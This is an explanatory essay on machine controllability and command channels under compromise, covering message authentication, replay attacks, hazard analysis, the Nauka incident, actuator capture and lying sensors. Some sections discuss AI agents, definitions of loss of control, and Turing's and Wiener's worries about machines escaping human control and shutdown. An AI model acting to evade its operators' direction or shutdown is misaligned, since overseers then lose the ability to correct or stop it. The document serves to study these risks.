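# Controllability of machines and the reliability of their command channels under compromise

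## From an order to an action: what designers assume

A machine is controllable if the orders available for it can bring it to a chosen state. Control theorists treat controllability as a mathematical property of aircraft, power stations and other systems that they can describe with equations. Security engineers study who else could send orders to the same machines, or block or change the orders on the way. AI researchers use the word for a newer question, whether people can still direct, correct or stop a system that makes its own plans.

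The basic arrangement is the same in all these fields. An operator, the person or body entitled to give the machine orders, makes a decision, which passes through a command channel. The channel is everything between the decision and the machine's action, including buttons, software, cables, radios and sometimes other people. The operator's view is the information that comes back about what the machine is doing. A compromise is a state in which someone else can read, block, alter or issue the orders or reports, or has changed the machine. Loss of control is a state in which the operator's orders no longer determine what the machine does, and it can happen without an intruder.

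### Closing a valve

An operator in the control room of a chemical plant sees the level in a tank rising and clicks a symbol on her screen to close the inlet valve. The plant runs on operational technology, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes as programmable equipment that interacts with the physical environment by monitoring or controlling devices and processes.

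The console turns the click into a short message, such as "device 7, set output 12 to 0", and sends it over the plant's network. Device 7, a small industrial computer near the pipework, acts on the message as if the sender were entitled to give the order. The console may have required a password that morning, but device 7 receives no evidence of that. In a February 2026 guide quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, the US cybersecurity agency CISA writes that many plants still use old protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks, so an intruder can impersonate a device or modify a message in transit.

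In such a plant, the order lacks authenticity (assurance that it comes from the party it claims to come from) and integrity (assurance that nobody has changed it on the way). One common check provides both. The console and the device share a secret number, the key. The console computes a short code from the message and the key and attaches it to the message. The device repeats the calculation and checks that the two codes match. Someone without the key can't produce the right code for a new message, and if they change "output 12" to "output 13", the old code no longer matches.

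But the code alone doesn't show when a message was sent. An intruder could record the genuine "close" message, including its code, and resend it later, when closing the valve would cut off a reactor's coolant. The code would still match. Designers defend against this attack, called a replay, by having the device check the message's freshness. The message carries a running number or time stamp in the part that the code covers, and the device rejects anything old.

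The order also has to arrive, and soon enough to matter, which is availability. An order to close the valve that turns up after the tank has overflowed is worth about as much as no order. (Secrecy is missing from this list because reading an order does no harm by itself, although a replay does begin with someone listening.)

Availability can conflict with the other properties, because a device that rejects doubtful orders will also reject the operator's own order when a key has expired or a clock has drifted. Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, according to CISA, but fear for availability is one of the main reasons that plants have not adopted them, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Some owners take the cheaper step of keeping the old protocol and adding a gateway that checks traffic between parts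 of the network. Messages outside the gateway's coverage remain unprotected. CISA interviewed owners and operators for its guide, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), so the finding about availability is good evidence of what they worry about but weaker evidence of how often a security check has stopped a genuine order.

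Once the message is inside device 7, the designers assume that the device is still the machine they built. The checks so far give the operator no evidence of this, because they only help the device verify the sender. If someone has replaced the device's program, the new program can verify the code correctly, discard the order and report success.

The device must then interpret the order correctly. For example, "Set output 12 to 0" cuts the current to a small electromagnet, and the direction of a spring determines whether this closes or opens the valve. If a maintenance crew fits a valve of the opposite type and nobody updates the software, an order to close the valve will open it, even if the order is genuine, unaltered and punctual. In a chemical plant, preventing such errors is usually a routine matter of keeping the wiring lists correct. It is much harder when orders are given in ordinary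 language.

Designers next assume that the actuator, the part that physically moves the valve, does what the device commands. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for finding hazards in complex systems, lists reasons it might not: failure, loss of power, wear, conflicting commands from another controller, and a wrong rule about which command has priority. In one of its examples, an aircraft's braking computer sends a correct command to the wheel brakes on landing, but they don't respond because an adversary had earlier injected a command that switched them to an alternate mode, which bypasses the computer. The computer's command could pass every check described above and still have no effect.

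Finally, a report travels back, and the operator assumes that it is true. This assumption can fail even without an attack. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened during a pressure surge and then failed to close, according to *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to plant owners eight days later. The control room had no indicator of the valve's position, because the designers had relied on a signal that the command to close had been sent. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* counts this among the root causes and remarks that such a signal "is not an adequate proxy". After the accident, the NRC required plants to show the position of these valves in the control room, according to its *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing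 Requirements*.

A real sensor helps, but an accurate reading can still mislead. Leveson and Thomas describe a wheel-speed sensor that reads zero because the wheels have locked, even though the aircraft is still sliding down the runway.

### Four ways for an order to do harm

An order can be authentic, intact, fresh and on time and still wreck the plant if it is the wrong order. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method the handbook teaches, starts with this problem. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. Each loop has a controller (a person or a program), the actions it can order, the feedback it gets, and a "process model", which is the controller's representation of what it controls. The analyst then looks for the circumstances in which each control action leads to a hazard.

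Leveson and Thomas recognise four cases, and illustrate them with automatic brakes on an aircraft:

- The controller does not give the action when the situation needs it: no braking during the landing roll.
- It gives the action where that is hazardous: braking during a normal takeoff. Too little braking on landing belongs here, and so does uneven braking that swings the aircraft sideways.
- It gives the action too early, too late or in the wrong order: braking that begins too many seconds after touchdown.
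- It ends the action too soon or keeps it up too long: the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The last case applies only to actions that have a duration. If the computer sends separate "start braking" and "stop braking" commands, releasing the brakes too soon counts as giving the stop command too early. The handbook calls the list provably complete. That seems right, though mostly as a matter of logic, because an action is either absent or present, and if present, it has some content, a time and perhaps a duration. An analyst using the list can still overlook circumstances that matter. For the tank, "closing the valve while the pump upstream is running" is easy to miss.

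After finding the hazardous cases, the analyst looks for their causes. The controller may have given a bad order, often because its process model was false, or it may have given a good order that the channel, the actuator or the process kept from having its intended effect. To cover security, the analyst asks one more question at each point, which is whether an adversary could cause the same thing by injecting, spoofing, tampering with or intercepting the order or the feedback. One analysis can cover both accidents and attacks because a brake that stays off endangers the aircraft equally whether the cause is a wiring error or a blocked signal. But this may simplify slightly too much. A wiring error rarely coincides with a false report that all is well, while an intruder can arrange both and choose when they happen. A backup that protects well against independent faults may therefore protect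 much less against an intruder.

### What "controllable" means, and to whom

Reliability is how dependably a part does its job. A solid-fuel rocket motor can be very reliable, but in most designs no order can put it out once it burns. It is obedient, since it carries out every order it can receive, yet uncontrollable when it comes to stopping. Security is also distinct from controllability. A valve on an open network with no password is highly controllable but insecure, because anyone who finds it can operate it.

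The most confusion arises over whether the controlled party will obey. Leveson and Thomas warn twice that drawing a control relationship does not mean assuming obedience. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, for example, but pilots may disregard an instruction when the safety of the flight requires it. Similarly, designers may not want a machine to execute every order.

Control theory defines controllability most narrowly. A mathematical model of a system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs takes it from one to the other in finite time. Observability, whether one can work out the state from the measurements, is a separate property. The definition of controllability assumes that the chosen inputs arrive and does not specify who chooses them.

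ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability more broadly, as the property that lets a controller intervene in an AI system's functioning. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller well enough for control, and to accept and execute instructions that change that state. The first condition is observability, which control theorists treat as separate from controllability. The specification also treats an uncertain state as unsafe, which is strict but reasonable after Three Mile Island.

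Much of TS 8200 concerns the transfer of control. Orders enter a system at control points, such as a switch, a software function or a signal receiver. In a transfer, one controller releases a set of these points and another takes them over, as when a driver takes the wheel back from an automatic system. A hijacking fits this description, except that nobody authorised the new controller. The specification defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", which leaves unclear whether the agent must be authorised too. It defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe one in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. ISO/IEC list security as a possible cause, but a captured machine that promptly executes its captor's instructions would not clearly qualify.

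In recent AI work, the machine at the end of the channel is usually a language model. A language model is a large neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values, that developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions. It takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The surrounding software reads the model's output, carries out any action it specifies, such as running a program or sending an email, and feeds the result back as text, repeating this for many steps. In the valve example, the model does the job of the software that interprets the order, but its rules of interpretation came from training and were not written line by line by an engineer.

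For the model itself, that makes it hard to draw up the list of states and permitted transitions that TS 8200 recommends, and AI researchers tend to define control by what people can still do. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) separate three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, instruction is conveying to it what it should do, and control is keeping or regaining command of the situation, especially when the other two have failed, for instance by shutting the system down or dismantling it. They grant that pulling the plug is in a sense another instruction, interpreted by the laws of physics, but treat it separately because it can override every other channel.

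Definitions of failure also differ. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies STPA to systems containing AI, quotes two. One, from the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, is humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The other, from the International AI Safety Report, is AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. If a thief copies a model and runs it, the second definition does not apply, because someone still controls the model. Under the meaning used here, which depends on the operator's orders, the operator has lost control of that copy. Barrett and colleagues limit their analysis to a simple arrangement, leaving out groups of agents and systems that modify themselves, and do not try to judge whether a model's aims are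 right.

### Early doubts about obedient machines

People worried that a machine might not stay under orders before any of this equipment existed. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the concern in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He said that machines that could talk to one another and sharpen their wits would outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a radio talk the same year, he mentioned a remedy, "turning off the power at strategic moments".

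How seriously he meant it is open to argument. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* reads him as poking fun at the fear, and he went on to compare the danger with that of being superseded by the pig or the rat. Although the humour is plain, the remark about the power is in a clause that begins "Even if we could", so it does not promise that the switch will work.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. His main reason, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), was speed. People may not understand a machine's actions until long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is too late to be useful. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles and motor nerves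 work but the patient cannot sense where his limbs are, and so cannot stand. An operator who has a working off switch but no timely information is in the same position. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory is set to maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The part about information has held up best, and the valve at Three Mile Island illustrated the same point nineteen years later. Other parts are weaker. Wiener cited programs that learned draughts and beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and concluded that they had escaped "completely effective control". They had become unpredictable, but anyone could still switch them off. He also argued that slaveholders want a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and that nobody can have both in full. This is an analogy rather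 than a demonstration, though it identifies a conflict that did not arise with the valve: a better interpreter of orders may also be better at finding reasons not to follow them. His practical conclusion was that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

### Whoever holds the channel

Wiener's concern is a machine that departs from its orders, but perfect obedience is also a problem when an intruder can give the orders. Suppose that engineers repair every link at the chemical plant, so that device 7 closes the valve on every authentic, intact and fresh order and always reports the truth. An intruder who takes over the operator's console or copies the key can then close the valve just as reliably, because device 7 can check only whether the sender holds the key. Every gain in the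 machine's obedience also helps whoever captures the channel, and an override that beats all other orders, of the sort Critch and Krueger describe, is the most useful part to capture.

Designers can make the machine refuse some orders. An interlock that keeps the valve open while the pump runs will stop an intruder from closing it to burst a pipe. It will also stop the operator on the rare occasion when she has a good reason to close the valve, unless she has an override, which the intruder can then look for. How strict to be depends on whether it is more harmful for the machine to refuse its owner's orders or to carry out a stranger's. Missile designers have reason to fear the stranger's orders more, but designers of an emergency shut-off may well prefer a button that anyone in the room can press.

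## Controllability when part of a machine is in other hands

An intruder may capture only part of a machine, such as one thruster out of three or two sensors out of five, while the operator keeps the rest. If known equations describe the machine, control theorists can work out quite precisely what the operator can still do. They use "controllability" in a narrow sense, to mean the ability to move the machine from any state to any other.

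### Kalman's test

The state of a machine is a list of numbers that sums up its past. Anyone who knows the present state and all the inputs to come can calculate what the machine will do. An input is a quantity that the operator can set from moment to moment, such as the push of a motor. In a linear system, the simplest kind, the two combine in one equation:

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x is the list of n state numbers, x′ is their rate of change, and u is the list of inputs. A and B are fixed tables of numbers (matrices). A describes how the state changes without inputs, and B describes how the inputs affect it.

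Take a cart with a mass of 1 on a straight track without friction. Its state consists of its position and its velocity, because the position alone does not determine where the cart will be a second later. The input is the force on the cart. Velocity changes the position, and force changes the velocity:

position′ = velocity
velocity′ = u

The operator cannot change the position directly, but she can change it through the velocity. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman devised a test that accounts for such indirect effects. The column B lists what the input changes immediately. For the cart it is (0, 1), because the input changes the velocity but not the position. The column AB lists what that change causes in turn, which for the cart is (1, 0), a change of position. For a system with n state numbers, one writes B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side as a matrix. The system is controllable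 exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent. The cart's two columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable.

Now take two rooms with thick insulation between them and a heater in the first room only. With both temperatures measured relative to the outdoors, the equations are:

first′ = −first + u
second′ = −second

B is (1, 0) and AB is (−1, 0). These lie along the same line, so the matrix [B AB] has rank 1, but the test requires rank 2. The operator cannot use the heater to change how the second room cools.

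A system that passes Kalman's test cannot necessarily stay in every state it can reach. The cart, for example, can pass through any position at any velocity, but it can stay only where its velocity is zero. The test also assumes that inputs can be as large as necessary. If the input must lie between −1 and 1, the system x′ = x + u still passes, but from x = 2 its state grows by at least 1 per second whatever the input. The system x′ = −x + u passes too, but its state decays towards zero by itself, and no permitted input can raise it from 0 to 2. With limited inputs, a system can reach every target only if its state neither grows nor decays by itself.

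Observability is the corresponding property for sensors. If the readings are y = Cx, the state can be worked out from them if and only if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. A cart with a position sensor is observable because two readings a moment apart also give its velocity. A cart with only a speedometer is not observable, since the operator can add up the distance travelled but cannot learn where the cart started.

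### The Nauka module

Both tests assume that every actuator follows the operator's orders, but on 29 July 2021 some of the thrusters on the International Space Station did not. About three hours after the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked that morning, its thrusters began to fire. Eight minutes later, the station lost attitude control, the ability to hold its orientation in space, according to SpaceNews' *Station loses attitude control after Nauka docking Starliner launch delayed*.

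Flight controllers in Houston could see Nauka's thrusters firing on video but could not order the module to stop. It took direct commands only from a ground station in Russia, and the next pass over Russia was more than an hour away, according to EarthSky's *Nauka module mishap that sent ISS tumbling more severe than reported*. The controllers used thrusters elsewhere on the station to counter the thrust until Nauka ran out of fuel. The station had been without attitude control for about 45 minutes. Its tilt was first reported as 45 degrees, but Padmanabhan and Ornik (2025), in *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority*, put it at up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns. The Russian space agency blamed a "short-term software failure", according to Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021).

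For Houston, the situation was much the same as if somebody had captured the module, although nobody had attacked the station. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) uses the incident to motivate a general theory. In what the paper calls a partial loss of control authority, some actuators produce inputs that the operator does not choose, and these can take any value in the actuators' range, up to full force. The operator can measure these inputs but cannot change them.

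Bouvier and Ornik argue that existing control theories for faults and disturbances don't cover a machine that has lost some of its actuators to someone else. Robust control keeps a machine steady against disturbances much smaller than its controls, such as gusts of wind, whereas a captured thruster may be as strong as any other. Adaptive control estimates unknown quantities while the machine runs, which works only if they change slowly, but a hostile input can reverse instantly. Fault-tolerant control handles broken actuators, but usually only those that have jammed in one position or lost some of their strength.

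Actuator problems are common enough to matter even without attackers. Padmanabhan and Ornik report that actuator faults and similar changes make up 44% of all faults in spacecraft attitude control. They also mention the 1997 crash of an F-117A, in which missing fasteners between a hydraulic actuator and the wing contributed to uncontrolled deflections.

### What is left after cancelling

A hypothetical small craft moves through a fluid so thick that its velocity is the sum of the pushes from its thrusters. It has no drift, so it stops as soon as the pushing stops. Each thruster can push with any force between −1 and 1.

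With three thrusters, the craft can move at speed 3. Suppose an intruder takes one of them. The operator's two thrusters can supply anything from −2 to 2, but she has to reserve up to 1 to cancel the intruder's push, which leaves her a range from −1 to 1. She can still reach every target, but at a third of the original speed. No plan would do better in the worst case, because an intruder who always pushes away from the target at full force limits the net push towards it to 2 − 1 = 1.

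If the craft has two thrusters and the intruder takes one, the operator can cancel the intruder's push but has no thrust left to steer with. If it has three and the intruder takes two, she cannot even hold the craft in place, because the intruder can push with force 2 against her 1.

If k of a craft's n equal thrusters are captured, the operator is left with the push of n − 2k thrusters, and the craft keeps (n − 2k)/n of its speed. Each capture removes two thrusters' worth of push, because the operator loses one thruster and must use another to cancel it. She can therefore steer only while fewer than half of the thrusters are captured.

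Real machines move in several directions and have actuators of unequal strength, so the leftover is a set of combined pushes and not just a range of numbers. Bouvier and Ornik split the equation into the part that the operator keeps and the part that she has lost. With G standing for the effect of the lost actuators and w for their inputs, it becomes:

x′ = Ax + Bu + Gw

A push z belongs to the leftover set, Z, if the operator's actuators can produce z − Gw for every w the lost actuators can produce. The operator can then cancel whatever the lost actuators do and still deliver z.

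A duality theorem by the mathematician Otomar Hájek makes this set useful. It relates the real machine to a simpler, imaginary one, x′ = Ax + z, which has no hostile parts and whose operator may use only pushes from Z. By the theorem, the real operator can bring the state to zero at time T against every hostile input exactly when the imaginary machine's operator can bring its state to zero at time T. If a plan works for the imaginary machine, the real operator can follow it by cancelling the hostile push at each moment and adding the planned one. The less obvious converse means that no strategy beats cancelling the hostile push and steering with what remains. Bouvier and Ornik extended the theorem from the zero state to any target.

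Bouvier and Ornik call a target resiliently reachable if, for every hostile input, the operator has a response that reaches it in finite time using only what she has seen of that input so far. They call a machine resilient if every target is resiliently reachable from every starting state. The duality theorem turns this into a question about an ordinary machine with limited inputs, and the answer depends on three conditions. Kalman's rank test must give n when the directions in Z replace B. The state must neither grow nor decay by itself (every eigenvalue of A must have a real part of zero). And the machine must have no natural motion that the leftover pushes can drive in only one direction. When every actuator can push equally hard both ways, as Bouvier and Ornik assume, passing the rank test guarantees the third condition.

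The cart shows the effect of inertia. If it has three equal motors and an intruder takes one, the leftover force runs from −1 to 1, the rank is still 2, and the cart's state does not grow or decay by itself, so the cart is resilient. The available acceleration drops to a third, but a trip that starts and ends at rest takes only √3, or about 1.7, times as long, because distance grows with the square of time. With two motors and one captured, the operator can cancel the intruder's force but cannot brake, so the cart keeps rolling at whatever velocity it had. A space station behaves the same way. Cancelling Nauka's thrust exactly would have left the station turning at a constant rate, so the controllers needed extra thrust to stop it.

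Bouvier and Ornik acknowledge that most systems fail the condition on growth and decay, so are not resilient in their sense. Intact machines can fail it too. A heated room that loses warmth to the outdoors, for example, cannot reach every temperature even when the operator controls all its heaters. When the leftover pushes still cover all the directions in which the operator's own actuators can push, the damaged machine is resilient exactly when the intact one was controllable with limited inputs. For machines that are not resilient, Bouvier and Ornik calculate a smaller set of states that the operator is guaranteed to reach. They also give a weaker condition for bringing the state back to zero, which allows natural decay but not growth.

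An even spread of strength across a machine's actuators matters more than the number of actuators. In a model of a fighter jet, Bouvier and Ornik note that swivelling the engine exhaust turns the nose more strongly than all the other actuators combined. They expect the jet to survive losing control of any one of the other actuators, but not of the exhaust swivel.

### The price in time and fuel

A resilient machine can still be too slow to be useful. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier, Xu and Ornik, 2021) measures this delay by dividing the shortest time the intact machine needs to reach a target by the shortest time the damaged machine needs against the worst hostile input. The machine's quantitative resilience is the lowest value of this ratio over all targets. A value of 1 means no delay, and a machine that is not resilient scores 0.

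Finding the value looks like a very hard problem, with four optimisations nested inside one another. For machines without drift that lose one actuator, they reduced it to a single easy one. The worst target always lies along the line in which the lost actuator pushes. Suppose that the remaining actuators together can push λ times as hard along that line as the lost one can. Before the loss, the machine could move along it at a speed of λ + 1, and afterwards only at λ − 1, so the quantitative resilience is:

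(λ − 1)/(λ + 1)

For three equal thrusters λ is 2, which gives the one third found above. For two it is 1, which gives 0.

In one example, an operator steers the opinions of two people through five media channels. The system is resilient, because she could lose any single channel and still bring the two to any pair of opinions, but that doesn't show how much the loss would slow her down. Losing a channel that hardly influenced either person would slow her by a factor of 1.1 at most, while losing one that both of them trusted could slow her by a factor of 39.5.

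In another example, Bouvier and colleagues use 14 inputs to describe the thrust of a spacecraft that changes its orbit with weak thrusters. Losing any one of six inputs would put some targets out of reach, and losing one of the other eight would make the craft up to 6.8 times slower. These figures may be unreliable, because for one manoeuvre they also list a delay factor of 151 after losses for which they give a worst-case factor close to 1, and the two cannot both be right.

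Fuel use is a separate problem. In the models so far, hostile thrusters never run out of fuel, whereas the controllers in Houston were able to hold out until Nauka's tank was empty. Padmanabhan and Ornik calculate how much more energy all the actuators, including hostile ones, may use in total in reaching a target at a fixed time. Designers can use this figure to decide how much reserve fuel a craft should carry.

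### How many sensors can lie

Cancelling and steering both depend on knowing the state. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) studied what happens when an attacker controls some of the sensors. In their model, the plant's state changes in discrete steps, with x(t+1) = Ax(t), and p sensors measure Cx(t) at each step. The attacker controls up to q of these sensors and can make them report any values. The operator knows A and C, but not which sensors the attacker controls.

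The simplest case is a well-stirred tank with five thermometers. If the attacker controls two of them, the other three still agree, and the operator can go with the majority. If there are only four thermometers and the attacker controls two, the operator may see two readings of 20 degrees and two of 30 degrees, with no way to tell which pair is correct.

The general proof follows the same idea. Take two different states, P and Q, and find the sensors whose readings over time would differ between them. Suppose there are at most 2q such sensors, and divide them into two groups, red and blue, with at most q in each. Now compare two scenarios:

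- The true state is P. The attacker holds the red sensors and makes them send the readings that belong to Q.
- The true state is Q. The attacker holds the blue sensors and makes them send the readings that belong to P.

In either state, the operator receives Q's readings from the red sensors and P's readings from the blue ones. The remaining sensors give the same readings for both states. Her records are therefore identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can distinguish P from Q.

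Conversely, if two states can produce the same record with q false sensors each, their true readings differ on at most 2q sensors. So if every pair of states differs on more than 2q sensors, each record fits only one state. Since there are only p sensors, this requires 2q to be less than p, so the attacker must hold fewer than half of them. The operator can tolerate at most two false sensors out of five, one out of four and none out of two.

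Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all systems reach this limit within n steps. "Almost all" means that choosing the numbers in A and C at random would have zero probability of producing an exception. Engineers do not choose them at random, though, and often install each sensor to measure something that no other sensor covers. If every sensor reads one quantity and the quantities do not affect one another, a single false sensor can hide the state. If the plant instead moves each quantity past every sensor in turn, the same number of sensors can tolerate the maximum number of false ones.

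Fawzi and colleagues' own test, on a model of a power grid with 35 sensors and ten state variables, had such a weak spot. They ran 200 simulations for each number of attacked sensors, and recovered the state every time with up to four sensors attacked and in more than 90% of runs with up to 12. But they exempted the sensor that measures a generator's rotor angle, because the system is unobservable without it. An attacker free to choose any sensor could prevent recovery of the state by attacking only that one.

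Even when the state can be recovered in principle, it may take too long to calculate. The best possible method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the record, but this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly when there are many sensors. Fawzi and colleagues replaced it with a related problem that computers solve efficiently, minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that show them. This faster method is somewhat less resilient. On a random system with 20 sensors, where the theoretical limit is nine false sensors, it recovered the state in every run only when fewer than six were false.

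### Knowing the state and steering it

Fawzi and colleagues proved that if a controller brings the plant to zero fast enough whichever q sensors the attacker holds, then the plant's state can also be recovered despite the attack. An operator who only wants to steer the plant therefore gains little by giving up on recovering its exact state. Under this result, their separation of estimation from control, designers lose nothing by building an attack-resistant estimator first and connecting it to an ordinary controller.

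The proof uses the indistinguishable scenarios again. Suppose that the state could not be recovered. Then, given suitable attacks, a plant that starts at zero and a plant that starts somewhere else could produce the same readings forever, and the controller would give both the same orders. The plant that starts at zero has to stay there, so those orders must have no effect on it. They then have no effect on the other plant either, so that plant evolves as it would without a controller. This means the controller has not brought it to zero as fast as it was supposed to.

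"Fast enough" here means faster than any of the plant's natural motions dies away. Without this condition the result is false. For example, a plant whose state halves at every step will settle to zero without a controller, and false readings cannot stop it, though they may prevent anyone from learning its state. This exception seems to deserve more than a remark, because it gives designers a practical reason to prefer plants that settle by themselves.

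When an attacker also controls actuators, the one-half limit still applies to the sensors but not necessarily to the actuators. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact condition for recovering the state. If the attacker controls up to r actuators and s sensors, the state must still be recoverable with any 2s sensors removed and the inputs of any 2r actuators unknown. Some systems meet this condition even when the attacker controls every actuator, since enough uncompromised position sensors can show where a craft is regardless of who is moving it.

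An operator who knows a machine's state may still be unable to bring it back under control. Fawzi and colleagues point out that, in general, no control law can stabilise a machine when an attacker can send arbitrary inputs to its actuators. Bouvier and Ornik can guarantee more because they assume a limit on the force a hostile actuator can exert.

### Can the operator do better than one half?

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that the limit is too strict and that an operator can often recover the state with half or more of the sensors under attack. Suppose four of six sensors are under attack. For each possible set of four attacked sensors, the operator calculates the state from the other two. One of these sets is correct, so the true state is on a finite list of candidates.

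The operator must pick out the true state from the candidates. In one of Liu's methods, the operator leaves out one more sensor than the attacker can control, which in this example means calculating the state from each sensor alone. The two uncompromised sensors then give the same answer, while carelessly chosen false readings give answers that disagree with one another. This method needs extra redundancy, because each sensor's readings over time must be enough by themselves to determine the whole state. A second method needs less redundancy and discards candidates that do not follow the plant's equations from one step to the next. Both methods recovered the state exactly when Liu tested them on a system with four false sensors out of six.

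Both methods fail if the attacker makes the false readings consistent with one another. Liu considers this very hard, because the attacker would have to know the relevant matrices, solve the equations and inject the right values at the right times. But an attacker who has a model of the plant and knows its inputs can simulate the plant from a false starting state and send the readings that the four captured sensors would give in that simulation. The operator would then see four sensors consistent with the false state and two with the true one. Intruders have shown operators false readings that looked normal.

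Liu shows that the answer is certain if the correct candidates outnumber all the others on the list, but a short calculation shows that this never happens once the attacker holds half the sensors. Liu is also wrong to object that the earlier proof by Fawzi and colleagues allows for 2s false sensors when the attacker holds a fixed set of only s. The red and blue groups belong to two alternative scenarios. The attacker holds only one group in each, and the operator does not know which. The worst-case limit therefore stands, and Liu's contribution is a way to recover the state despite attackers who are numerous but poorly coordinated.

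### Where the assumptions give way

All the exact results depend on linear equations that the operator knows, and engineers usually get these by approximating a machine near one working condition. The fighter jet's equations, for example, hold near Mach 0.3 at an altitude of 2,000 metres. A station that has turned one and a half times is well outside the range where equations for small tilts apply. Padmanabhan and Ornik extend the theory to nonlinear machines, but they have to approximate the energy by treating a quantity that depends on the controls as fixed. Their bound covers the loss of a single actuator, and they tested it on one simulated academic system. It held up well there, but it is an estimate and isn't guaranteed to hold.

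For their sensor results, Fawzi and colleagues assume that uncompromised sensors are exact, and they leave the effect of noise as an open question. Other researchers have since studied noisy versions. With noise, an attacker can hide small falsifications within ordinary measurement error, so the operator can at best know the state approximately.

The results on sensors also assume that the attacker controls the same set of sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that capturing another sensor takes much longer than estimating the state, and that an attacker is unlikely to give up sensors already captured. Both arguments are reasonable if the attacker breaks into devices one at a time, but they are much weaker if the sensors share a network, a supplier or a password. If all five readings travel over one cable, a single break-in can falsify all of them, exceeding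 the limit of two. Designers need to count the separate break-ins an attacker would have to make, which may be far fewer than the number of sensors.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the operator can read the lost actuators in real time. Bouvier and Ornik assume a sensor on every actuator, including malfunctioning ones, and Padmanabhan and Ornik even allow the operator to know hostile inputs in advance. The controllers in Houston could see the thrusters firing, but an intruder who has captured a thruster may well have captured its sensor too. The operator would then have to infer the hostile input from its effects on the rest of the machine. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues show that the operator can do this whenever she can recover the machine's state, though possibly with a delay.

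Even a short delay matters. If one of the craft's two thrusters is hostile, the operator might learn of each hostile push a tenth of a second late. When the intruder switches from full force one way to full force the other, the operator's thruster keeps cancelling the old push and so adds to the new one. The craft moves at speed 2 for a tenth of a second and ends up 0.2 units from the position she was supposed to be able to hold. Her own orders may also be late or lost, which none of these calculations allow for.

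## Limits on delivering an order over a bad channel

The guarantees for captured thrusters and false sensors assume that the operator's messages arrive on time and unaltered. On a radio link or a shared network, those messages may be lost, arrive too infrequently to keep up with the machine, or be false. Better equipment can make these failures rarer, but there are proven limits to what any equipment can guarantee.

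### When messages vanish

In 1975, three computer scientists published a puzzle about two groups of gangsters trying to coordinate through unreliable messages. The database researcher Jim Gray retold it in 1978 with generals, and it became known as the Two Generals problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will be defeated. They have no plan yet, and their only link is a messenger who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured.

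General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A will not attack unless he knows that the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. But B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would not know whether that reply arrived.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, give a short proof that no number of messages can guarantee that two generals attack together if the enemy might catch their messengers. Suppose that some procedure does guarantee a joint attack, and consider the last message to arrive before the attack. Its sender attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also have attacked if the enemy had caught the messenger. Since the procedure never lets one general attack alone,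 the other general must attack in that case too. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same argument removes the message before it, and so on until none are left. The general who did not make the plan would then attack without ever having heard of it, which is impossible.

The proof requires only that a message could be lost, so the generals cannot coordinate an attack even on a night when the messenger gets through every time. *Common knowledge revisited* states that any correct procedure guarantees that neither general ever attacks.

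This hardly matters for a single valve. Device 7 can close the valve as soon as the order arrives, and the operator learns that it has closed if the report gets through. It matters more when two parties have to act together or not at all, as when one control room hands a plant over to another. If the old room gives up control before it hears that the new one has taken over, a lost message can leave nobody in charge. If it waits for confirmation, a lost confirmation can leave both rooms giving orders. Designers can choose which of these failures to risk, but they can't rule out both.

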